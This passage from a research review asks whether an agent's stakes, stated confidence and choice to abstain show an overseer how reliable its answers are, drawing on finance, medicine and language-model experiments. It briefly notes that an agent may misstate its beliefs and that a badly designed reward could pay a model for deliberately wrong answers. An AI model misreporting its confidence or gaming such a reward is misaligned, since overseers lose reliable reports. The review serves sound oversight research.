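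An earlier, larger experiment had similar results. In *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov, 2017), more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events, some by trading in a market and others by stating probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities. But according to Penn Almanac's *prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*, the most accurate forecasts came from using a statistical algorithm to combine the probabilities that teams stated.

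These experiments count against the idea that people reveal what they know only when they bet. They are less informative about a single coding agent. A market price combines the orders of many traders, although in Dana and colleagues' market the ten most active traders accounted for 44% of the shares ordered. An overseer with one agent has no other agents' bets to combine, and she wants to know whether that agent's larger stakes go with better answers. An agent might also have a reason to misstate its beliefs, which the traders did not.

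### Fund managers' largest bets

Professional investors show which of their ideas they trust most by how they divide a fund. In *Best Ideas*, Antón, Cohen and Polk (2021) studied American share funds from 1983 to 2018 to see whether the stock each manager seemed to believe in most did better than the manager's other stocks.

The largest holding is not always the one the manager believes in most. A fund with 6% of its money in a company that makes up 6% of the stock market is only copying the market. Antón and colleagues therefore started from the *tilt*, the holding's share of the fund minus the company's share of the market. They also allowed for risk, since a manager who puts the same extra money into a more volatile stock presumably expects more from it. Their measure of conviction is proportional to

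tilt × volatility,

where volatility means the part of the stock's ups and downs that the market as a whole does not explain. Suppose a fund is 6 points overweight in a steady company with a volatility of 20%, and 5 points overweight in a riskier one with a volatility of 40%. The scores are 120 and 200, so the riskier company counts as the manager's best idea even though the tilt towards it is smaller.

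The analysis covered only the quarter of funds with the strongest convictions by this measure. The typical best idea took up 10.6% of the fund. Best ideas beat the market and the managers' other stocks by 2.8 to 4.5% a year, depending on the benchmark. In one of the main tests, they earned 0.37% a month more than expected from six standard features of stocks, such as company size and recent price gains. The funds' holdings as a whole earned only 0.06% more, which could be due to chance. Lower-ranked ideas also tended to earn less. The top five each earned reliably more than zero, and ideas six to ten all earned less than any of those five.

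This result comes from comparing bets by the same manager, much as an overseer compares patches by the same agent when ranking them. The effect is small. Suppose a stock's return is about 10% above or below its benchmark in a typical month. An average advantage of 0.37% then means that the stock beats its benchmark in about 51.5% of months instead of 50%. An investor who holds hundreds of such stocks for years can profit from that, but an overseer judging a single idea would learn almost nothing from it.

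Part of the reason is that share prices already reflect most of what investors know, so even an excellent manager has only a small edge. A coding agent's patches have no market price, so its stakes could separate good work from bad far better than a manager's do.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Best Ideas* (Polk, 2011), a draft from ten years earlier, put the advantage at 1 to 2.5% a quarter, or roughly 4 to 10% a year. Antón and colleagues found some evidence that the advantage had shrunk over time during good years for the economy and the stock market. They mention that skilled managers may have left for hedge funds and that banks had begun selling products based on the idea.

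The evidence on hedge funds conflicts. Antón and colleagues found that hedge funds' best ideas earned 0.28% a month more than expected, while their holdings as a whole earned 0.01% more. But Amir-Ghassemi, Papanicolaou and Perlow (2020), in *Aggregate Alpha in the Hedge Fund Industry*, examined nearly 1,500 hedge funds using the same kind of regulatory filings and found no significant difference between best ideas and the rest. The results may differ because the two teams chose funds or defined best ideas differently. Fund size may also matter: in Antón and colleagues' data, best ideas did well in hedge funds with up to $100 million in shares, while the estimates for funds with $10 billion or more were negative, though most could be due to chance.

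Lamont, in *Concentrated portfolio managers*, accepts the result for mutual funds but warns that even if a manager's best idea beats her other 99, it doesn't follow that investors should hire managers who hold only a few stocks. He reviews studies of such managers and finds little evidence that they do better. He also collects cases of great conviction that ended badly. One manager had 17% of his fund in the payments company Wirecard in 2019 and said the next year that he was "extremely comfortable" with it. The shares eventually lost about 98% of their value.

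### Investors who trade the most

People who trade shares with their own money also back their judgment, and they pay for each trade whether or not it turns out well. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) followed 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The average household earned 16.4% a year and the households that traded most earned 11.4%, while the market returned 17.9%.

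Before costs, the frequent traders did about as well as everyone else, so their stock choices were not good enough to cover the cost of the trading. Odean and Barber examine the trades more closely in *Overconfident*. An investor gains by switching stocks only if the one she buys beats the one she sells by more than the cost of the trade. On average, the stocks investors bought did worse than the ones they sold, by more than 2% over the following year. Commissions, taxes and other costs more than doubled the loss.

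Barber and Odean conclude that these investors are overconfident and so trade when they would do better not to. An overconfident agent that can abstain would make the same kind of mistake by answering too many questions, so its choice to answer would be weak evidence that it was right.

Bonaparte and Cooper (2010), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, argue that rational households could produce the same pattern. People also sell shares when they need cash, for instance, or to restore the mix of investments they want. These trades lower their returns but aren't evidence of their opinion of the stocks. If a household trades often for these reasons, an observer who treats each trade as a bet will overestimate its confidence.

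### Executives who keep their options

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for overconfidence in how chief executives handle their own money. Companies often pay executives partly in stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day of the grant. If the shares rise, the executive can *exercise* the option, buying at the fixed price and selling at the market price. Most options last ten years and can be exercised after four.

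An ordinary investor gains by keeping such an option as long as possible, because she can spread her risks elsewhere. A chief executive cannot sell the option or legally hedge it, and her salary and reputation already depend on the company. Once the shares have risen far enough, a cautious executive should therefore exercise the option and invest the money elsewhere. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) call an executive a "Longholder" if she ever kept an option into its last year even though the shares began that year at least 40% above its exercise price. They take the 40% threshold from a model of a fairly risk-averse executive with two thirds of her wealth in the company. For most Longholders the shares were far above this threshold, typically about 250% above the exercise price.

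The stakes were large, since the shares covered by an option package entering its final year were worth $5.5 million on average. If executives with more at stake knew more, Longholders should have profited from waiting. Malmendier and Tate compared what Longholders earned with what they would have earned by exercising up to five years earlier and buying a fund that tracks the stock market. On average, the Longholders would have done better to exercise early, although the difference for a one-year wait could be due to chance. Waiting also exposed them to much more risk.

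Longholders also bought other companies more often than other chief executives did. Among 394 large American firms between 1980 and 1994, they made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 firm-years (16%), compared with 343 of 3,249 (11%) for the others. Investors also thought less of their deals. Over the three days around the announcement of a bid, the buyer's shares fell by 0.90% relative to the market under a Longholder and by 0.12% under other executives. These price changes reflect what investors thought of the deals, which may differ from how the deals turned out.

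Malmendier and Tate consider several other reasons for keeping an option:

- *Inside information.* An executive may know that her company is worth more than investors think. But Longholders did not profit from waiting on average, and the extra acquisitions were clearest among those who lost by it.
- *A taste for risk.* This would explain why an executive keeps options and buys companies, but not why investors dislike the deals or why Longholders are more reluctant to pay for them with shares.
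- *Inertia.* More than two thirds of Longholders had made other transactions in their company's shares or options in the two years before, so few had simply forgotten.

Overconfidence is consistent with all of this, but it may not be the full explanation. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the option measure with detailed assessments of executives' personalities. Longholders had several traits associated with overconfidence, but also some associated with lower ability. An executive might hold on to her options because she overrates her company or because she does not understand the risk. Either way, her large stake is poor evidence that the company will do well.

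How much executives invest also depends on how much cash their company has. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) found that overconfident executives' investment follows their company's cash flow more closely. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Executive Hubris Distorts Investment Decisions*, a typical chief executive invests 19 cents of each additional dollar of cash, and an overconfident one invests 36. Overconfident executives think outside investors undervalue their company, so they dislike selling shares to raise money. They invest too much when cash is plentiful and may cut back when it runs short, so Malmendier and Tate (2015) warn against equating overconfidence with investing too much. An overconfident executive can commit more or less money to a project without changing her opinion of it.

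### Physicians who see no need for another test

A physician commits to a diagnosis when she stops looking for evidence against it. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013), Ashley Meyer and colleagues studied this by giving 118 physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder, and revealing each case in stages, from the patient's history to test results. The physicians gave their diagnoses, rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and could ask for further tests, a second opinion or reference materials.

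The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. The physicians asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, so they had some sense of the difficulty, but they greatly underestimated it.

A supervisor who judged a physician's accuracy by their willingness to go without tests would have been relying on the same faulty confidence the physician would have reported if asked. The cases were on paper, and physicians might be more careful with real patients. More care would help most if it made them doubt their wrong diagnoses more than their right ones.

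### Why a larger commitment can mean knowledge or error

Antón and colleagues compared bets by the same person, while Barber and Odean compared different people, as did Malmendier and Tate, so both patterns can hold at once. Suppose two coding agents each submit 200 patches, half at a lower stake and half at a higher one.

| Agent | Stake | Patches that work |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 credits | 70% |
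| Cautious | 10 credits | 90% |
| Bold | 20 credits | 40% |
| Bold | 40 credits | 60% |

Each agent tends to stake more on correct patches, with an AUROC of 0.66 for the cautious agent and 0.60 for the bold one. But if the overseer ranks all 400 patches together by stake, the AUROC is 0.39, worse than guessing, because the bold agent stakes more and is right less often. She should compare each stake with what the same agent usually stakes. Someone who sees only one large stake from an unfamiliar agent cannot tell whether the answer is unusually good or the agent is unusually bold.

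People differ in skill as well as boldness. *Can individual investor beat the market* (Coval and Hirshleifer, 2019) finds that some individual investors earn profits that known strategies do not explain. In Antón and colleagues' data, the best ideas of managers with the strongest past results beat those of managers with the weakest by 0.38% a month. A large bet from someone with a good record therefore deserves more weight than the same bet from someone with a bad one. Records can also mislead, because luck produces many good ones, especially among people who take large risks. Lamont points out that lists of the very rich include people who put everything into one successful company but leave out those who did the same with a company that failed.

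An agent also tends to be overconfident in its largest bet, because it selects that bet for its high estimate. If an agent estimates the chance of success for 100 equally good patches, with some random error in each estimate, and stakes the most on the patch with the highest estimate, it has picked the one it overestimated most. If the patches differ in quality, the top one is probably better than average, but by less than the agent thinks. Fund managers face this problem when they choose their best idea from around 160 stocks, yet their choices still contained some information. Executives bidding for a company face it too, since the bidder who most overestimates the target's value is likely to offer the most.

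Feedback may explain some of the remaining difference. A fund manager can compare many positions with the market every quarter, while a chief executive makes few acquisitions and may wait years to learn how they turned out. Most Longholders had also watched their company's shares rise several times over before they held on too long, and might reasonably, if wrongly, have taken this as proof of their judgment. Physicians often never hear that a diagnosis was wrong, because the patient recovers anyway or goes to someone else.

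Malmendier and Tate cite research in which people were especially overconfident about outcomes they were highly committed to and thought they controlled. Lamont describes a related mistake in investors who study one company for a thousand hours and come to feel almost certain about it. In these cases the commitment may produce the confidence. A coding agent might have a similar bias when it judges a patch it wrote. An overseer could check for this by asking a fresh copy of the agent to stake credits on the same patch.

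Bearing their own losses does not explain whose stakes were informative here. The households and executives risked their own money, yet their commitments were poor guides to success. The fund managers mostly risked other people's money, although their pay and jobs depended on the results, and their larger bets did slightly better than their smaller ones. A Longholder who sincerely believes in her company has no doubts that would lead her to risk less, and neither did the people who fell for Koriat and Goldsmith's misleading questions.

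## Language models: stated confidence compared with readiness to stand by an answer

Most research on confidence in language models compares it with accuracy. An experiment published in June 2026 also compared confidence with whether the models withdrew their answers when given the chance. It is the closest test so far of whether a model's stated confidence and its willingness to stand by an answer give the same information.

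### The record from 2022 to 2026

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that the probabilities a language model assigns to its answers can be well calibrated when it picks from fixed options or answers yes or no. However, training chat models on people's ratings of their answers can distort those probabilities. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues reported that the confidence these models stated could be better calibrated than their probabilities. In 2024, Miao Xiong and colleagues tried many ways of asking models how confident they were and found that stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to do better.

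Models were extremely overconfident on very hard questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 expert-level questions. The first models tested answered fewer than 10% correctly, with calibration errors above 80%. By August 2025, calibration errors on its leaderboard ranged from 34% to 89%. These results are close to the worst case for overconfidence, because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly.

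Newer models do better on ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and scored their stated confidence by its squared error. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses and always states 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than guessing. The score also rewards accuracy, so a low score doesn't by itself prove good calibration.

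*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measures calibration and discrimination (AUROC) separately. In three sets of tests, the stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6 had calibration errors of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08 and AUROCs of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.67. Gemini 3.5 Flash had larger calibration errors (0.08, 0.22 and 0.16) and AUROCs of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.75. An overseer could therefore trust Claude's average confidence in all three sets, but in two of them its confidence in individual answers was a mediocre guide to which were right.

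Stated confidence has also improved relative to an alternative that takes more compute, the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. In the first set of tests, agreement was slightly better than stated confidence for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.81 against 0.79) but clearly worse for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.75 against 0.85).

### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, which later layers can use to process that token and the ones after it. Researchers can read the activations of an open model, or change them and see how its output changes.

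In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used these methods to find out whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, or assesses each answer as soon as it finishes and stores the result. They mostly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. Their prompt gave a question, the model's answer and a line break, followed by a request to rate the answer. Gemma reads only from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

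The model's confidence was already present in its activations at the line break. The researchers calculated the average difference between activations on high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and added it to the activations at the line break. This raised or lowered the rating that the model later gave. The same change one token later had no effect. When they transplanted line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged.

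They then blocked the position where the model writes its rating from using information directly from other parts of the prompt. With a short prompt, blocking access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking access to the question and the answer changed only about 10%, no more than blocking access to an irrelevant token. Gemma therefore seems to assess an answer as the answer ends, store the assessment and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

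The stored assessment contains information beyond log-probability confidence. Six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, where the model picks its first word, had no effect on stated confidence. Despite the extra information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

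### Standing by an answer or withdrawing it

The extra content may reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, using a task modelled on the experiments in which rats waited for water. The model answers a question, then rates in a separate request how likely that answer is to be right. In another request, it sees the question and its answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to a user, or abstains, which sends "I don't know". When the model rates its answer, it does not know that it will later have this choice.

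The user was fictitious and the model had nothing to gain or lose, so this is a much weaker commitment than a stake. However, the standard prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

Kumaran first tested four models that answered without writing out their reasoning. He used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro, a set of harder science and mathematics questions with ten. He recorded the models' log-probability confidence and asked for stated confidence in two formats, a ten-step verbal scale and a number from 0 to 100. For each signal he calculated two AUROCs, one for how well it separates right answers from wrong ones and one for how well it separates answers the model later commits to from those it withdraws. The table gives both AUROCs for SimpleQA, using the 0-to-100 format for stated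 confidence.

| Model | Stated confidence: right or wrong | Stated confidence: commit or abstain | Log-probability: right or wrong | Log-probability: commit or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The *decision-truth gap* is the AUROC for abstention minus the AUROC for correctness. For GPT-4o's stated confidence, it is 0.84 − 0.60, or +0.24. GPT-4o's stated confidence predicted fairly well whether it would stand by an answer, but predicted poorly whether the answer was right.

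The gap for stated confidence averaged +0.16 across all 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format. The gap for log-probability confidence, averaged over 23 combinations, was indistinguishable from zero. A more neutral prompt, without the warnings, produced much the same pattern.

### Whether abstaining is just a cut-off on confidence

A positive gap could arise even if stated confidence were only an honest estimate of correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 60% for half of its answers and 80% for the other half. Its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.62 for correctness, as it did for the witnesses who did the same. If the model then applies a cut-off, withdrawing every answer it rated at 60% and keeping the rest, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and the gap is +0.38.

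Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing from stated confidence whatever it shares with log-probability confidence, the best available measure of the evidence for an answer. He fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from log-probability confidence, then subtracts the prediction from the stated confidence to get a residual. If the line predicts 80% for an answer and the model states 90%, the residual is +10 points.

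Kumaran removed log-probability confidence from the confidence models stated on the verbal scale. The residual still predicted abstention in all eight non-reasoning settings (each setting is one model on one set of questions), with a median AUROC of 0.64. It predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49. When he instead removed stated confidence from log-probability confidence, the residual predicted both abstention and correctness, with medians of 0.63 and 0.69. He concludes that stated confidence combines an estimate of correctness with a separate readiness to commit.

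He argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be pure noise and would predict neither outcome. This does not follow if the model applies its cut-off to the noisy estimate. Suppose the estimate is equal parts evidence and random error, both normally distributed, and the model withdraws the lower half of its answers. The error is unrelated to correctness, so its AUROC for correctness is 0.5. But an error that lowers the estimate makes the answer more likely to fall below the cut-off, so the error alone predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83. A cut-off on a noisy estimate therefore produces the pattern Kumaran found.

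Kumaran also points out that in several settings the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, which pure noise would not produce, but his method of subtraction can. On MMLU-Pro, 98.6% of Gemma 4's usable numerical confidence ratings were 100. The fitted line rises slightly with log-probability, so subtracting it from a nearly constant number ranks the answers in reverse order of log-probability. The residual's AUROC was 0.22, close to the 0.20 that log-probability confidence would score if its ranking were reversed. Stated confidence varies more in the other settings, but models still often use only a few values, so low scores there are also weak evidence that the residual is more than noise.

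A regression that included all the signals avoids this problem. Log-probability confidence alone accounted for 42–87% of what the signals could explain about correctness, and each format of stated confidence typically added only about 2%. For these four models, then, stated confidence adds very little information about correctness beyond what log-probability provides.

The error in the model's confidence rating is related to its later decision about whether to commit to the answer. The model gave the rating and made the decision in separate requests, so an error that arose only in writing down the rating could not have affected the decision. Both must therefore draw on a common source. That source could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness, and the residual analysis cannot show which.

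If a coding agent states 90% confidence in its patch and also stands by it, both could come from the same misjudgment, so an overseer may not have two independent pieces of evidence.

### Models that reason before answering

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four models that reason at length before they answer: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. He added two harder sets of questions, Humanity's Last Exam and the hard part of SuperGPQA. He showed the models their earlier reasoning both when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to keep it.

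Stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 settings, with a median decision-truth gap of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where confidence was almost always near the top of the scale and predicted abstention little better than chance. GPT-oss-120B's confidence on MMLU-Pro was unusually informative about correctness, with an AUROC of 0.77, but it predicted abstention even better, with an AUROC of 0.96.

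Log-probability confidence was much less useful for these models. By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, it usually gives one option a probability near 1, however uncertain it was earlier. Kumaran therefore measured the probabilities near or at the end of the reasoning, in the seven settings where he could get them. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than these probabilities in four of the seven.

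This also weakens the residual analysis for reasoning models. Kumaran found that stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention after he controlled for correctness and log-probability confidence. But controlling for a poor measure of the evidence removes little of the evidence's effect, so much of what remains may still reflect doubt about the answer.

### Reading and changing the decision inside a model

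Kumaran next looked for the decision whether to stand by an answer in Gemma 4's activations just after it answered a SimpleQA question. He trained two *probes*, simple classifiers that take activations as input. One predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.66. The other predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer, with an AUROC of 0.94, although the model had not yet been asked to choose.

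The decision to keep or withdraw an answer formed mostly after Gemma 4 had given it. A probe at the end of the question predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68. After the answer, the decision probe's readings fell into two clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that Gemma 4 later withdrew, so the model seems to have already separated the answers it would keep from those it would withdraw.

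The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is weaker evidence than it looks that the model's readiness to commit is separate from whether it is right. The choice to commit depends on the text and the model itself, so the model's activations could in principle contain everything needed to predict it. Whether the answer is right depends on the world, and no probe can find a fact that the model never learned. A model with little knowledge would therefore show a similar difference even if it estimated its chances honestly.

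Kumaran then changed the activations to test whether they affected Gemma 4's decision to commit to an answer. He took the average difference between activations on answers with high and low stated confidence, and removed the part that overlapped with the same difference for log-probability confidence. He added the remainder to the activations while the model was deciding. Shifting the activations towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while shifting them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it seldom abstained anyway.

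Something specific to stated confidence can therefore change whether Gemma 4 answers or abstains. The direction specific to log-probability confidence also changed abstention, so both kinds of confidence affect the choice. The test covered one model, with 200 questions per condition. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

### How far to trust a committed answer

The experiment also shows that commitment itself predicts correctness, though sometimes only weakly. With the standard prompt, models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in all 24 settings, by 3 to 26 percentage points. With the neutral prompt, the smallest difference was only half a point, for Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro.

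Differences of this size improve accuracy only modestly. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, then withdraws 20% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It keeps 48 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 67% of its committed answers are right. The overseer gains 7 points of accuracy and loses 28 answers, 12 of them right. In general, if the model's accuracy is a, and it withdraws a share r of its right answers and w of its wrong ones, the accuracy of its committed answers is

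a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)(1 − w)].

Applying this to some of Kumaran's settings gives very different results.

| Model and questions | Accuracy of all answers | Right answers withdrawn | Wrong answers withdrawn | Accuracy of committed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA, cautious prompt | 64% | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA, neutral prompt | 64% | 28% | 46% | 70% |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA, cautious prompt | 58% | 14% | 17% | 59% |
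| GPT-oss-120B, MMLU-Pro, cautious prompt | 86% | 3% | 29% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 (reasoning), Humanity's Last Exam, cautious prompt | 9% | 7% | 27% | 11% |

GPT-4o's committed answers were right 80% of the time under one prompt and 70% under the other, although the answers were identical. An overseer who rewords her instructions therefore has to measure again how reliable commitments are. Qwen 3 stood by about three quarters of its answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and 89% of those were wrong.

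These figures can be compared directly with stated confidence using AUROC, which for a yes-or-no signal is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two withdrawal rates. By this measure, the choice to commit scored between 0.51 and 0.63. Stated confidence on the ten-step scale scored higher in 22 of the 24 settings. Over the 16 settings with reasoning models, stated confidence averaged 0.63 and commitment 0.57. In the eight settings without reasoning, log-probability confidence scored higher than both.

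Commitment does worse than stated confidence partly because it offers only two options. If confidence after right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, splitting a signal with an AUROC of 0.63 at its midpoint lowers the AUROC to about 0.59, and the drop is larger if the model seldom abstains. The models' choices may therefore be based on information as good as their ratings. But these scores provide no evidence that the choices reflect knowledge missing from the ratings.

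The choice might still help an overseer who already has the stated confidence predict whether the answer is correct. Kumaran's regressions do not test this, because they use confidence to predict both the choice and correctness, but do not use the choice to predict correctness. The models also risked nothing by committing, and a penalty for wrong answers might make them choose more carefully.

### Training models with bets and scoring rules

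Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. This doesn't reward a model for reporting uncertainty or penalize it for guessing wildly. Several researchers have tried to correct this by making the reward also depend on stated confidence.

In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), Paul Stangel and colleagues treat each confidence report as a bet. A model that states a probability q receives a reward of log q if its answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is −0.67 when it states 60% and −0.98 when it states 90%. The reward for a wrong answer is −2.3 at a stated 90% and −4.6 at 99%. Because this is a proper scoring rule, stating a probability is equivalent to choosing from a menu of bets. Stangel and colleagues report much better calibration after training, including on tasks that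 the training did not cover.

Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the usual reward for a right answer and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q, its expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by reporting its confidence honestly. It should also choose the answer most likely to be right, because p² rises with p.

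Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty would not always preserve this property. A model that has a 50% chance of being right, and says so, would expect a score of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It could get zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0%. With the squared error, the honest attempt scores 0.25 on average and the deliberate mistake still gets zero. Developers who reward confidence and correctness together need to check that a deliberate mistake doesn't score higher than an honest attempt.

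Damani and colleagues measured calibration on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, at almost the same accuracy. Calibration also improved on tasks not used in training, but calibration errors on those tasks often remained large.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a similar limit with a different method. He had Gemma 3 4B, a small model, answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. His planned version of the training left out questions where the model's most common answer was wrong. That removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, and the AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

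Cacioli then put those questions back, a change he had not planned in advance. The model became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with its AUROC on new trivia questions rising to 0.77, but it remained badly calibrated. It now almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%, and its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%. Its accuracy on trivia also fell from 57% to 50%. On MMLU, a broad exam that was not part of the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

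Kumaran suggests that current training may reward models for sounding suitably cautious without tying that caution to correctness. He proposes training the internal assessment that a model uses both to state its confidence and to decide whether to commit. Rewarding accurate confidence reports might train that assessment, or it might change only the reports. For example, a coding agent could learn to state an accurate 55% confidence in a doubtful patch but still submit it as readily as before. An overseer who relies on what the agent submits would therefore need to retest both its choices and its stated confidence after the training.

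## Language models: answering or declining when errors cost more

The models in Kumaran's experiment lost nothing when they stuck with a wrong answer. Other researchers have tested what models do when they lose points for wrong answers.

### How sure an agent should be before it answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns nothing. By the same reasoning as for an agent that bears only a share of its losses, an agent with credence p should answer only if

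p ≥ L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Lowest credence at which to answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

If an agent followed this rule, answering under a high penalty would show that it was confident. An answer at L = 10 would mean its credence was at least 91%. If the agent was also well calibrated, at least 91% of such answers would be right. An overseer could estimate the agent's credence more closely by asking the same question under several penalties in separate conversations. An agent that answered at L = 3 but abstained at L = 10 would have a credence between 75% and 91%. An agent following the rule should never abstain at a low penalty but answer at a higher one.

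Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that instead of deducting L points for an error, an examiner can create the same incentive by scoring errors at zero and giving L/(1 + L) points for abstaining. A penalty of 3 points thus becomes 75% credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns R points, a wrong one loses L and abstaining scores zero, the confidence threshold for answering is L/(R + L). *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used four such settings, from 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one (a threshold of 11%) to 1 point and −8 (89%).

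*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the rule gives an agent an incentive but does not ensure that the agent can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the rule. In their set-up, RiskEval, they gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They explained the scoring in the prompt and asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. They varied only the penalty, from 0.1 to 100. The models had to work out the threshold themselves and were not told whether their answers were right.

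The models abstained about as often at high penalties as at low ones. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But if confidence stays the same while the threshold for answering rises from 9% to 99%, a model should abstain much more often. On GPQA, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 68%, and its choices agreed with the rule on only 0.5% of the questions.

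Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence. They divided each score by 1 + L to make scores comparable across penalties. On this scale, a model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus the threshold, so one that is right 10% of the time scores −0.81 at L = 10. A model that always abstains scores zero. The table gives averages over penalties of 10 or more.

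| Model | Last Exam: own choices | Last Exam: outside rule | GPQA: own choices | GPQA: outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 | −0.169 | −0.289 | −0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |

The outside rule raised the scores of all ten models on both sets of questions. But all ten still scored below zero on Humanity's Last Exam, so they would have done better by withholding every answer. The best score on GPQA was only 0.007. The models' stated confidence was good enough to show that most answers were not worth the risk, but it seldom helped find the ones that were.

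On the school mathematics, GPT-5-nano's readiness to answer was a better guide to whether it was right than its stated confidence, which averaged 81%, about 16 points below its accuracy. The outside rule therefore withheld many right answers, and the model's score across all penalties fell slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425.

Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to abstain if they were not confident enough, but it made almost no difference. However, both prompts asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged the models to answer rather than abstain.

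### Choosing and following a threshold

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their four-phase experiment used 1,000 four-option questions from SimpleQA.

In the first phase, models had to answer every question. GPT-4o got 63.7% right, and the researchers recorded its log-probability confidence, rescaled to match its accuracy. In the second phase, they offered abstaining as a fifth option and warned the models, as in Kumaran's later experiment, that some questions might have no right answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

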